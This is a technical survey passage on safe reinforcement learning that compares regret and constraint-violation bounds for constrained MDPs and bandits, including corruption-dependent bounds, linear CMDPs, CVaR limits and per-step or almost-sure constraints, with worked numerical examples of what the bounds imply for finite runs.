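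In a CMDP, one episode can exceed the limit by up to H, so the fraction becomes ρ/(ρ + H), which is less than 5% for H = 20 and ρ = 1. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves a guarantee with a fraction of order ρ/(ρ + H) and violation of order √T. "Best of both worlds" means that the same algorithm handles both random and adversarial constraints without being told in advance which it will face.

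*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with an algorithm called WC-OPS. Without Slater's condition, WC-OPS keeps regret and positive violation to Õ(√T) when constraints are random, and signed violation to Õ(√T) when they are adversarial. In the adversarial case, its regret is also Õ(√T), but measured against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward that any policy could earn without constraints.

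The fraction does not shrink with H because Stradi and colleagues define ρ more strictly. Their definition requires some policy to have a slack of at least ρ at every state-action pair it might visit, in every episode. Its total slack is then at least ρH, while the other policy can exceed the limit by at most H, so H cancels out of the mixing calculation. The calculation uses only this maximum excess for the other policy, so that policy need not be feasible even on average.

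WC-OPS plans optimistically, like SV-OPS, but can give recent costs more weight. While its total violation stays below a threshold of order H²S√(AT), up to logarithms, it uses an ordinary average, so after 1,000 visits to a state-action pair the newest cost has a weight of 1/1,000. The violation is very likely to stay below the threshold if costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. If it rises above the threshold, WC-OPS increases the weight of new costs so that its estimates adapt more quickly when an adversary changes the costs.

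### Bounds that grow with the amount of corruption

A fractional guarantee can be wasteful when the costs change only slightly. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, instead keep the full benchmark that is feasible on average and let the bounds grow with the amount of change. They study bandits, in which the losses can change arbitrarily. For one constraint, their corruption C is the smallest possible value of

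Σₜ Σₐ |cₜ(a) − c(a)|,

where cₜ(a) is the average cost of action a in round t and c is any fixed list of costs. With several constraints, C is the largest of these values. If the average costs never change, C is 0.

Their algorithm keeps both regret and positive violation to Õ(√T + C), without knowing C in advance, if the learner sees the cost of every action after each round. In the relief case of the A/B example, the cost of A is +1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half, so C = T and the bound guarantees nothing. A single change in cost is enough to cause this, because C measures the total distance of the costs from a fixed value, not the number of changes. If A instead cost +1 in 100 of 10,000 rounds and −0.5 in the rest, C would be 150, which is not much larger than √T = 100.

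The main difficulty is that corrupted observations can make the benchmark look infeasible, so an optimistic learner excludes it. A learner that knew the amount of corruption, C, could widen its confidence intervals to allow for it. The algorithm does not know C, so it uses a gradual update that can recover quickly when the benchmark leaves the set of allowed policies and then returns.

Bandit feedback makes this harder, because the learner may not have tried the right actions often enough. The algorithm therefore begins with about T^β rounds of uniform exploration, for a β chosen in advance. The bounds, up to logarithms, are

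regret: T^β + C × T^(1−β), positive violation: T^max(1/2, β) + C.

The second term in the regret bound reflects how much corruption can distort the exploration data. Corruption of C can shift an average over T^β samples by up to about C/T^β, and an error of this size in each of T rounds adds up to C × T^(1−β). With β = 1/2, the regret bound is √T + C√T, which is linear in T once C is of order √T. In the example with C = 150, the second term is 15,000, more than the number of rounds. With β = 3/4, the two regret terms are 1,000 and 1,500, but the main term in the violation bound rises from 100 to 1,000.

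| Benchmark | Regret | Violation | What the learner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible in every round, constraints seen exactly | √T | √T, positive | The benchmark may earn much less than one that is feasible on average |
| Fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward | √T against the fraction | √T, signed | Regret against the full optimum can be linear |
| Feasible on average, all costs seen | √T + C | √T + C, positive | No useful bound when C is of order T |
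| Feasible on average, bandit feedback, β = 1/2 | √T + C√T | √T + C, positive | No useful regret bound when C reaches √T |

The table omits logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. None of the guarantees in it ensures safety in every round, but *Safety in the Face of Adversity* achieves zero violation when the constraints change slowly and the learner starts from a known safe point. It measures regret against each round's best feasible action. If V is the total change in the losses and constraints over the run, its regret for convex losses is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3) or V^(1/7)T^(6/7), depending on the setting. Both bounds are sublinear only if V grows more slowly than T.

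## What the bounds imply for a finite number of episodes

A sublinear bound describes how violation grows with the number of episodes T, but an operator runs a learner for a fixed number of episodes. The operator needs to know how many of those episodes may be unsafe, when they may occur, and whether T is large enough for the bound to rule anything out.

### Counting unsafe episodes

Suppose a theorem bounds total positive violation by B. Each episode that violates the constraint by at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so at most B/ε episodes can do so. Müller and colleagues use this argument to explain in what sense their algorithm is safe during learning. With m constraints, the count is at most mB/ε, because positive violation counts only the constraint with the largest total.

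If B = √T and ε = 0.1, up to 1,000 of 10,000 episodes (10%) may exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, as may up to 10,000 of a million (1%). The permitted number therefore grows with T even though the permitted share falls. For a bound of the form T^a, the maximum number of such episodes is below T only when T exceeds ε^(−1/(1−a)). For smaller T, the bound allows every episode to exceed the limit by ε or more.

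| Bound on positive violation | Episodes needed, ε = 0.1 | Episodes needed, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|
| √T | 100 | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| T^(6/7) | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| T^(13/14) | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |

These figures set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms. The last row uses the T^0.93 rate of the regularised primal-dual algorithm. At one episode per second, 10¹⁴ episodes would take about three million years.

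The actual number of unsafe episodes can be much lower than B/ε. In the slow/fast example, OptCMDP had accumulated a positive violation of about 570 after 10,000 episodes. This total permits up to about 5,700 episodes with an excess of 0.1 or more, but only about 810 had one. All 10,000 episodes exceeded the limit by some amount. Since B/ε grows without bound as ε approaches zero, the argument cannot bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit by an arbitrarily small amount.

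Müller and colleagues point to a way around this. The learner aims for a tightened threshold, α − ε, so an episode breaks the real limit only if it exceeds the tightened one by more than ε. This happens in at most B/ε episodes. With B = √T and ε = T^(−1/4), that is at most T^(3/4) episodes, or 1,000 out of 10,000. Tightening the threshold also reduces reward. In slow/fast, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.15 cuts the best reward from 0.4 to 0.32, which adds 800 to regret over the 10,000 episodes. With the T^(13/14) bound, the same method gives ε = T^(−1/28). After 10¹⁴ episodes, ε is still 0.32, which is more than the limit of 0.25 in slow/fast.

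A bound on signed violation gives no count of this kind, as the one-in-four learner shows.

### When the violations happen

Very different runs can have a positive violation of 100. In slow/fast, it could come from about 133 consecutive episodes of "always fast", or from an excess of 0.01 in each of 10,000 episodes. The 133 episodes could occur at the start, while engineers are monitoring the system, or at the end, after monitoring has stopped.

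A bound that holds throughout the run restricts early violations more than late ones. If violation after t episodes is at most √t for every t, the learner can play "always fast" at most 13 times in the first 100 episodes. But a learner with no violations in its first 9,867 episodes could still play "always fast" in each of the next 133. The unused allowance carries over, so a long safe record does not guarantee that the next hundred episodes will be safe.

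Some proofs give more information than the final bound about when violations can occur. CV-OPS can violate the constraint only while it searches for a baseline. For OptCMDP, the violation in each episode is at most the estimation error for the policy it plays. That error tends to shrink, but it can jump, even late in the run, if the learner switches to a policy that visits unfamiliar states.

### Planned length and actual length

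Many algorithms need the value of T in advance. SV-OPS sets its step size in proportion to 1/√T, and Müller and colleagues set their regularisation weight and step size based on T. If an operator plans for 10,000 episodes and lets the learner continue to 20,000, the theorem does not cover the last 10,000.

Stopping early is less of a problem for positive violation. Its total never falls, so a bound of 100 at episode 10,000 also holds at episode 3,000, although a bound designed for 3,000 episodes would be about 55. A signed total can be higher partway through a run than at the end, so a bound for the final episode alone doesn't guarantee the same bound at earlier ones.

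Kitamura and colleagues designed UOpt-RPGPD to run without a planned end. They note that the usual exploration bonus after n visits is of order √(ln T / n), where T is the planned number of episodes, so it is larger for longer runs. Theirs is of order √(ln ln n / n), which depends only on the data collected so far. They also warn about algorithms that stop learning once they find a policy within ε of optimal, because that policy may still exceed the constraint limit. If ε is 0.1 and the policy exceeds the limit by 0.05, using it for another million episodes adds 50,000 to positive violation.

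The doubling trick lets an algorithm that needs the number of episodes in advance run without it. The operator runs the algorithm for one episode, then restarts it with a planned length of 2, then 4, 8 and so on. If the violation in each block is at most the square root of the block's length, the total after T episodes is at most about 3.4√T. Stradi and colleagues use this trick in the search phase of CV-OPS, whose length nobody knows beforehand.

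If each restart discards the old data, however, the exploratory violations recur after each one. OptCMDP in slow/fast would play fast with certainty for more than 50 episodes starting at episode 8,192, and again starting at episode 16,384. These bursts of violations become rarer but never stop, even though the total violation stays of order √T.

### What the failure probability leaves out

A high-probability bound does not limit violation in the runs where it fails. In slow/fast, a failed run of 10,000 episodes could have a violation of up to 7,500. With δ = 0.05, such runs could add 0.05 × 7,500 = 375 to the average violation over many runs, which is more than the √T = 100 that the bound allows in the other runs.

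Choosing δ = 1/T reduces this contribution to 0.75 and loosens the bounds only slightly, because δ enters them through a logarithm. For OptCMDP in slow/fast, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 widens the confidence intervals by about 18%.

Some theorems guarantee their bounds with a probability lower than 1 − δ. Stradi and colleagues prove that S-OPS meets the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 5δ. Their violation bound for SV-OPS holds with probability 1 − 8δ, and the regret bound with probability 1 − 10δ. An operator who wants 95% confidence that S-OPS is safe must therefore set δ to 0.01.

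These probabilities cover only unlucky samples from an environment that fits the model. If a robot's brakes wear out during the run and its average costs change, the theorem no longer applies, however small δ is.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

Stradi and colleagues' violation bound for SV-OPS is of order HX√(AT), where X counts a separate copy of each state for every step. The trivial bound is HT, because no episode can exceed the limit by more than H. With H = 10, X = 100 and A = 10, and the constant set to 1,

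HX√(AT) = 1,000 × √(10T), which is less than 10T only when T > 100,000.

After a million episodes, the bound allows an average excess of about 3.2 per episode. The allowed average falls to 0.1 only after a billion episodes. Until then, the bound also doesn't rule out an excess of 0.1 or more in every episode.

The theorem also has a logarithm, ln(TXAm/δ), under the square root. With one constraint and δ = 0.01, including it raises the break-even point from 100,000 to about 2.6 million episodes.

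Terms that do not grow with T can matter just as much. Written with X, the S-OPS regret bound of Zuo and Stradi is of order

H²X√(AT)/d + HX³A/d.

For the same problem with d = 1, the second term is 100 million. The sum falls below HT only after about 26 million episodes, compared with 10 million for the first term alone. This delay affects only the theorem's guarantee about reward. The guarantee that every policy meets the limit applies from the first episode.

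A "near-constant" violation bound can also be large. The bound that Zuo and colleagues prove for FlexDOME includes a violation of up to H for every episode of the algorithm's long initial period.

### How measured performance compares

An algorithm may perform well even when its bound is above the trivial one. The bound has to cover the worst CMDP of a given size, and its proof may add up several worst cases that cannot occur together. The published experiments suggest that actual regret and violation are often far below the bounds.

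Kitamura and colleagues bound the number of episodes in which UOpt-RPGPD has an error above ε by a quantity of order

(m + 1)^(7/2) × S^(7/2) × A² × H²⁵ / (ρ⁷ε⁷).

The algorithm was tested in simulation on a random CMDP with 30 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and one constraint. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10³⁹ episodes for a problem of this size, but in the simulation the policies quickly converged to the optimum. The published curves come from a single run, but other random seeds gave similar results.

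Müller and colleagues call their theorem's settings "overly pessimistic" and did not use them in their simulation. With H = 5 and T = 4,000, as in the simulated CMDP, and assuming ρ = 1, the theorem's regularisation weight would be about 0.31 and its step size about 0.0001. Each episode multiplies the part of their error bound that comes from the starting policy by 1 minus the product of these two numbers, so 88% of that part would remain after all 4,000 episodes. The settings they used instead gave lower regret than the theory suggests.

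Both experiments used small, randomly generated problems, which may be far from the worst case. The results are good evidence that the bounds are loose for such problems, but they cannot replace the bounds as guarantees for a new environment.

### Large state spaces with known features

All the bounds above grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice. Linear CMDPs avoid this dependence. The learner receives a list of D numbers, called features, for every state and action, and the transition probabilities have the form

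P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′),

where φ(s, a) is the known feature list and μ(s′) is unknown. Rewards and costs are also linear in the features. An observation in one state therefore improves the estimates for every state with similar features, and the bounds contain D instead of S.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends zero violation to this setting. Like the safe algorithms for small state spaces, its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, starts with a baseline policy whose margin d is known. It scores each action by combining an optimistic estimate of reward with λ times a pessimistic estimate of safety, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. This replaces OptPess-LP's linear program, which cannot be used here because it grows with the number of states.

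A small λ favours exploration and a large one favours safety. In each episode the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It tries the largest λ. If the resulting policy fails the pessimistic safety test, it plays the baseline.
2. Otherwise it tries λ = 0 and plays that policy if it passes.
3. If λ = 0 fails, it repeatedly halves the interval between a failing and a passing value, and plays the policy for the passing end.

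The number of halvings is of order H, up to logarithmic factors. By contrast, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs, which still allowed violations, needed on the order of T^H operations, or about 10⁴⁰ when T = 10,000 and H = 10.

With high probability, every policy that OPSE-LCMDP plays meets the expected-cost limit, and its regret is

Õ(H²√(D³T) + D³H⁴/d² + H⁴√(D⁵T)/d).

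The middle term comes from episodes in which the learner is still too uncertain about the baseline to play anything else. With D = H = 10 and d = 1, the bound allows on the order of 10 million such episodes, so a learner could play only the baseline for a run of 10,000 episodes and still satisfy it. The last term accounts for the regret due to pessimism, and it makes the regret bound larger than the trivial one until T reaches about 10¹¹.

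The method handles only one constraint. With several constraints, λ becomes a list of weights, and justifying the search would require a new argument that raising them makes the policy safer. The method also assumes that the features describe the environment exactly, which an engineer can rarely verify.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, use no baseline and let an adversary choose the losses, which the learner sees in full. Regret and signed violation are both Õ(T^(3/4)). The rate is worse than √T because the confidence intervals must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. To keep the Lagrange multiplier bounded, the algorithm mixes its policy with a uniformly random one, and each mixing step enlarges that set of functions. The algorithm therefore mixes only once every T^(3/4) episodes, or T^(1/4) times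 in total. The intervals widen in proportion to the number of mixing steps, which turns √T into T^(1/4) × √T = T^(3/4).

They also ran the algorithm ten times for 100,000 episodes on a simulated job-scheduling task. Average violation rose quickly at first and later returned to 0. Positive violation cannot fall, so the return to 0 means that later slack offset the early excess. The curve does not show that the early episodes were safe, or how large their positive violation was.

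### When the learner must find the features

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the features are known. The learner has a finite set of candidate models, which must include the correct one, and chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most likely. To tell the candidates apart, the learner has to try random actions, which it does in round t with a probability of order t^(−p), for a chosen p between 0 and 1.

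The policy the algorithm returns in each round does not include these random actions, so its safety can differ from that of the policy the learner executes. For returned policies, regret and signed violation are of order T^(1/2+p), which is √T at p = 0. But p = 0 means exploring at the full rate throughout. For executed policies, the random actions add a term of order T^(1−p), which is linear at p = 0. The two exponents are equal at p = 1/4, which gives T^(3/4) for the executed policies. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot can collide with things while exploring even if the returned policy is safe.

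A second version, REP-PD-H-TEG, bounds positive violation. For returned policies with p = 0, regret is of order T^(3/4) and positive violation is of order √T. For executed policies, the best choice is p = 1/8, which makes both regret and positive violation of order T^(7/8).

In each round, the learner follows its policy to reach a suitable state and then makes a few extra moves to collect data. Even the bounds for executed policies do not cover everything that happens during these steps.

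The next table shows when the bounds fall below the trivial ones, with D, A and H all set to 10, every safety margin set to 1, and constants and logarithms ignored. Zhou and colleagues use discounting instead of a fixed horizon, so 1/(1 − γ) = 10 replaces H. They also scale rewards so that the total is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Features | Regret | Violation | Episodes or rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
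| OPSE-LCMDP | Known | √T | Zero, with a known baseline | 10¹¹, for regret only |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | Known | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4), signed | 10²⁰ |
| REP-PD-TEG, executed policies | Learned | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4), signed | 10²⁰ |
| REP-PD-H-TEG, executed policies | Learned | T^(7/8) | T^(7/8), positive | 10⁴⁰ |

### From linear models to neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy, and often the value estimates, with neural networks. Lagrangian updates are easy to apply to these networks, but their guarantees do not readily carry over. Kitamura and colleagues point out that mixing all past policies, which the basic theory relies on for convergence, is impractical with deep networks.

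*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) analyses an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. Its bounds include errors from the limited range of functions each component can represent. The paper notes that one of these errors is very small for rich neural networks. But even a small error can make total regret or violation grow linearly if it never disappears. For example, if it leaves the policy 0.01 above the constraint limit in every episode, positive violation grows by 100 every 10,000 episodes.

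The analysis also assumes that every change in the policy's parameters noticeably changes its action probabilities. The paper cites work showing that certain neural networks satisfy this assumption, but many common ones do not. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling the weights and biases that feed a unit and halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the output.

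Zhou and colleagues' theorems require a finite set of candidate models, and bounds of this type usually grow with the logarithm of the set's size. That logarithm can be large for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32,000,000) settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. Zhou and colleagues also tested an approximate neural-network version of REP-PD-TEG on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, to see whether the learned features help in a complex environment. The theorems do not cover the approximations in this version.

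## Expected cost and actual harm

In the slow/fast example, the optimal constrained policy has zero violation, but over 10,000 episodes it incurs the cost about 2,500 times. The one-in-four learner incurs the cost exactly 2,500 times, with a positive violation of 1,875. If the cost is a collision, both cause about the same number of collisions.

How risk is distributed matters if each episode exposes a different person. The optimal policy gives everyone a 25% risk of collision, whereas the one-in-four approach makes a collision certain for every fourth person. Positive violation measures how far the risk in each episode exceeds the allowed level, not the number of collisions.

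Zero violation therefore means that the learner kept harm to the permitted rate, and total harm can still grow linearly with T. If every policy in a run meets the limit, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the actual total cost by

αT + H√(T ln(1/δ)/2)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For slow/fast with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,622. That is a real limit on harm, but 2,500 of it is harm that the designer allowed.

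### When the tolerable rate is zero or tiny

A designer who finds 2,500 collisions unacceptable can choose a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the optimal policy causes about 500 collisions and earns 0.24 per episode instead of 0.4. Lowering the threshold works well for harms that people will accept at some measurable rate, such as delayed deliveries.

A constraint on expected cost works less well when the tolerable rate is zero. No policy can then have slack, so S-OPS and MA-OPS have no baseline to explore from. OptCMDP still works, but its violation bound is of order √T. With a limit of zero, positive violation equals the expected total cost, so a bound of √T = 100 allows an expected 100 collisions.

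A tiny positive limit causes a similar problem. If α is one in a million, the limit permits an average of 0.01 collisions in 10,000 episodes, and a violation of √T = 100 is 10,000 times as much. The permitted total, αT, stays below √T until T reaches 10¹².

Estimating such a small rate is also hard. The confidence interval used earlier for OptCMDP, √(30.8/n), shrinks to one in a million only after about 3 × 10¹³ plays. A test designed for rare events would need only three million harmless episodes, because if n independent episodes of one fixed policy are all harmless, its collision probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. But the learner would need new evidence for every policy that takes untested risks.

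Low variation in an action's past costs is not enough to show that the action is safe. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that an unsafe action's observed costs can have zero variance until its first rare, costly outcome. Their algorithm, SVAE, therefore uses observed variance to learn about rewards faster, but not to decide which actions are safe.

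### Severity and tail risk

An expected cost also doesn't show how harm is distributed across episodes. Suppose an episode has 25 steps, each with a cost of at most 1. A "steady" policy incurs a cost of 0.25 in every episode, while a "gamble" policy incurs 25 in one episode per hundred and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 0.25 per episode, so any expected-cost limit that allows one also allows the other. Few people would consider them equally safe if a cost of 0.25 were a scratch and a cost of 25 were a death.

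The designer could give death a much higher cost, but as long as that cost is finite, some number of scratches still adds up to the same cost as one death.

Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is roughly the average cost of the worst fraction β of episodes. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, define it for a random cost X as

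CVaR = v + E[(X − v)⁺]/β,

where v, the value at risk, is the smallest number that X exceeds with probability at most β. For β = 0.05, steady has a CVaR of 0.25. Gamble has v = 0 and a CVaR of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Value at risk alone would make gamble look harmless, since disasters are rarer than one in twenty.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the fact that, for non-negative costs, CVaR is at most the expected cost divided by β. Gamble's CVaR equals this bound. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 0.25 by limiting only expected cost, a designer would have to set the limit at 0.0125, which would also exclude steady.

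In slow/fast, if the policy plays fast with probability p, the CVaR is p/β, up to a maximum of 1. Keeping the CVaR at or below 0.25 for β = 0.05 requires p ≤ 0.0125. At p = 0.0125, the expected number of collisions over 10,000 episodes falls from 2,500 to 125, and the reward per episode falls from 0.4 to 0.21.

CVaR still averages within the tail. With β = 0.05, CVaR is 5 for a policy that costs 5 in every twentieth episode, for one that costs 5 in every episode, and for Gamble, with its rare cost of 25.

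Kagrecha and colleagues study a bandit in which the learner wants the action with the lowest average loss among those whose CVaR meets a limit. Their algorithm, RC-LCB, keeps every action whose estimated CVaR is at most the limit plus a confidence width, then plays the one with the lowest optimistic average loss. The hardest actions to reject are "deceivers", which have an average loss no higher than the best permitted action but too much tail risk. If a deceiver exceeds the limit by Δ, RC-LCB plays it on average at most about

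log T / (β²Δ²)

times, up to constants. The factor 1/β² arises because the estimate averages only the worst βn of n losses. Random variation in their sum can be of order √n, and dividing by βn gives an error of order 1/(β√n). For β = 0.05 the factor is 400, and for β = 0.01 it is 10,000.

RC-LCB needs no safe action at the start, but it needs a known bound on how widely losses vary. It also has to learn about tail risk by playing actions that may be too risky. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that any algorithm that performs well on all problems of this kind must try each non-optimal action on the order of log T times. The algorithm can therefore keep playing an action with too much tail risk, though less and less often.

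If no action meets the limit, RC-LCB settles on the action with the lowest CVaR. At the end it also reports its estimate of whether any action meets the limit. When one does, the report is wrong with probability at most 1/T.

Tail risk is harder to handle over several steps, because the danger of an action depends on the cost already incurred. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) adds the accumulated cost to the state, so the policy can choose safer actions as that cost rises. Its algorithms approximate locally optimal policies. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a quantity such as velocity across a policy's states and actions. This controls the worst moments more directly than the worst episodes.

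Regret bounds exist for multi-step problems where the objective is CVaR, the average of the worst fraction β of returns. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) compares a learner with the policy that has the highest CVaR. This is ordinary reinforcement learning when β = 1, and it focuses on the worst possible path as β approaches 0. Regret is at least of order √(SAT/β) in the worst case, so this rate is ten times larger at β = 0.01 than at β = 1. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) matches this rate in its leading term without assuming that returns have a continuous distribution. These results do not bound how often a learner breaks a separate CVaR constraint.

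All of these measures describe a policy's distribution of outcomes. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) works with the losses that actually occur. Its goal is to keep the CVaR of the whole observed sequence below a target plus an error that vanishes as the sequence grows. By this measure, one-in-four and the optimal constrained policy are almost equally bad, since the worst 5% of 10,000 episodes would all be collisions under either. The error term still allows severe losses early in the sequence.

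### Limits on every step

A per-step constraint stops cheap steps from offsetting costly ones within an episode. In slow/fast, it leaves only slow, which causes no collisions.

This works only because fast always has a cost of 1. If fast causes a collision in one episode out of five, its average cost is 0.2. Several papers apply the per-step limit to this average, so a learner could choose fast every time and cause about 2,000 collisions in 10,000 episodes without violating the limit.

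Shi and colleagues impose a stronger condition by requiring the cost to stay within the limit for every next state an action could lead to. If a crash is a separate state with a cost above the limit, even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it makes an action unsafe. An action is also unsafe if it can lead to a dead end, a state with no safe actions.

Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the last step. It permits an action only if a pessimistic cost estimate meets the limit for every possible next state, and each of those states has a permitted action of its own. With D known features per transition, its regret is

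Õ(H³√(D³T)/Δ),

where Δ is the slack of a known safe starting policy, minus an allowance for how much cost can vary between next states. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has, in some environment, regret of at least order max(DH√T, H/Δ²).

The guarantee requires the learner to know in advance a set of safe states and actions to start from, together with their costs. The learner must also know every possible next state for every action, though not the probabilities. If the list of next states wrongly includes a crash, the learner may never try the best action, and if it omits a possible crash, the learner may cause it. The designer therefore has to do the most difficult part of the safety analysis, which is identifying the rare outcomes that are hardest to discover by experience.

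*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh et al., 2025) uses the per-step limit on average cost and assumes a known safe action in every state. Amani et al. (2021) also assumed that the available actions were "star-convex", meaning that the learner could move along a straight line in feature space from the safe action to any other. This lets the learner approach a risky action gradually and stop at the last point it has certified as safe.

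Driving does not always allow this. A car at a junction can wait for oncoming traffic or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but an intermediate speed could cause a crash, so the set of available actions has a gap. Near such a gap, a small change in the estimated costs can make a very different action available. The estimated value of a state can then jump, but the standard proof requires it to vary smoothly. Roknilamouki and colleagues found that Amani and colleagues had overlooked a related problem that arises even without gaps, and corrected the proof by accepting an extra logarithmic factor.

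Their algorithm for sets with gaps, NCS-LSVI, has two phases. It first picks random actions within a small distance ε of the safe action, all of which are safe because cost changes linearly with the features. It then explores optimistically among the actions it can certify. The proof requires the small region around the safe action to contain no gaps. For actions whose cost is within ι of the limit, it must also be possible to move a short way back towards the safe action. With d for the safe action's margin and D features, the regret is

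Õ((1 + 1/d)√(log(1/d) D³H⁴T) + 1/(ε²ι²)),

and with high probability every action meets the limit.

The constant term can be huge. With D = H = 10, unit noise and ε = ι = 0.1, the theorem's condition on the first phase requires about a billion episodes. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 episodes were enough for sublinear regret, and the learner never broke the safety limit. However, a separate trained module blocked actions that would lead to a collision, so the learner only had to stay in its lane. The test therefore supports the method for lane-keeping, but not for learning to avoid collisions.

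SVAE permits any action that might still be safe and removes actions as evidence against them accumulates, so it does not need a safe policy in advance. Its worst-case regret is Õ(S√(AH³T)). The total amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, summed over every step without letting steps below the limit offset those above it, is Õ(H√(SAT) + S²AH²). If every action whose average cost is above the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, this total grows only logarithmically with T.

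Rare dead ends make some problems slow. Suppose a dead end has two actions, each 0.1 over the limit. Recognising it takes on the order of 2/0.1² = 200 visits. If an otherwise safe action leads there once in a thousand times, the learner must play that action on the order of 200,000 times to rule it out. Zuo and colleagues prove that no reliable test can avoid this growth on a family of tree-shaped problems.

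### Constraints that must hold with certainty

The strictest constraints require zero probability of exceeding the limit. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit that receives a damage signal of 0 or 1 after every action. When the tolerable probability of damage is zero, the algorithm drops an action the first time it causes damage and never drops a safe action.

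An action that causes damage with probability 0.001 takes 1,000 plays on average to rule out. The expected number of plays of unsafe actions is at most the sum of 1/μₐ, where μₐ is the damage probability of unsafe action a. This bound doesn't grow with T, unlike the number of bad plays in an ordinary bandit, because one damaging outcome is enough to rule out an action, so each unsafe action causes damage at most once.

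The algorithm still has to cause damage to discover which actions are harmful. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that this is unavoidable without a model of the environment. One harmful event per action may be acceptable if the harm is a dented bumper, but not if it ends learning.

If even a small probability of damage is tolerated, one damaging outcome no longer proves that an action is unsafe. The learner instead needs a sequential test that compares two damage rates, which may require many more events. To detect every unsafe action in finite time, the learner must also accept some chance of discarding safe ones.

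A limit that must hold with probability one over several steps can be expressed as a damage budget. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give an example with two actions: "left" earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, while "right" ends the episode. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so its choice of action has to depend on the damage already caused.

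If the constraint limits only expected damage to 5, an optimal policy can go left with probability 5/6 at every step. It earns 5 on average, the same as the budgeted policy, but causes more than 5 units of damage in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of episodes and at least 20 units in about 2.6%. In this example, the firm limit removes the worst episodes without reducing average reward.

To plan with a budget, the learner calculates the smallest budget that makes each action safe. For every possible next state, it adds one unit if the move could cause damage, plus the smallest budget needed from there on. It then takes the largest result. Only which outcomes are possible matters, so the learner does not need to estimate their probabilities accurately. If every possible outcome has probability at least μ, then

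(1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state-action pair are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 15,200 samples per pair.

The result assumes a simulator that can produce samples from any state and a known value of μ, since no number of harmless trials can prove that damage is impossible. If μ is one in a million, the learner needs 15.2 million samples per pair. If every useful action carries some tiny risk, as in driving, a zero budget leaves only inaction or no feasible policy.

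| Algorithm | What the constraint limits | Required at the start | Regret | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-LCB | CVaR of each action | Bound on how widely losses vary | log T for a given problem | Yes |
| LSVI-NEW | Cost of every possible transition | Features, safe starting policy, all possible next states | √T/Δ | None, with high probability |
| NCS-LSVI | Average cost of every action | Features, safe action in every state | √T/d | None, with high probability |
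| SVAE | Average cost at every step | A safe policy exists | √T | Total excess of order √T |
| First-damage rule | Any chance of damage | Damage signal | Not studied | At most one damaging event per unsafe action |

The table omits terms that do not grow with T, and it omits logarithms where the regret is of order √T. LSVI-NEW and NCS-LSVI also require the conditions on features described above.

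### Harms missing from the cost signal

All these constraints depend on a signal that someone has to define and measure. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) argues that a learner needs a separate damage signal in addition to reward. A bound on violation applies to the recorded costs and the chosen threshold, whether or not they describe the harm people care about.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) addresses the case in which the threshold is unknown. Its examples include a car that enters a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a new drug with no established safe dose. At every step, the paper's algorithm, SPOT, observes the reward, the cost and a noisy sample of the threshold. It averages recent threshold samples over a window that grows with the run, and puts a confidence interval around the average.

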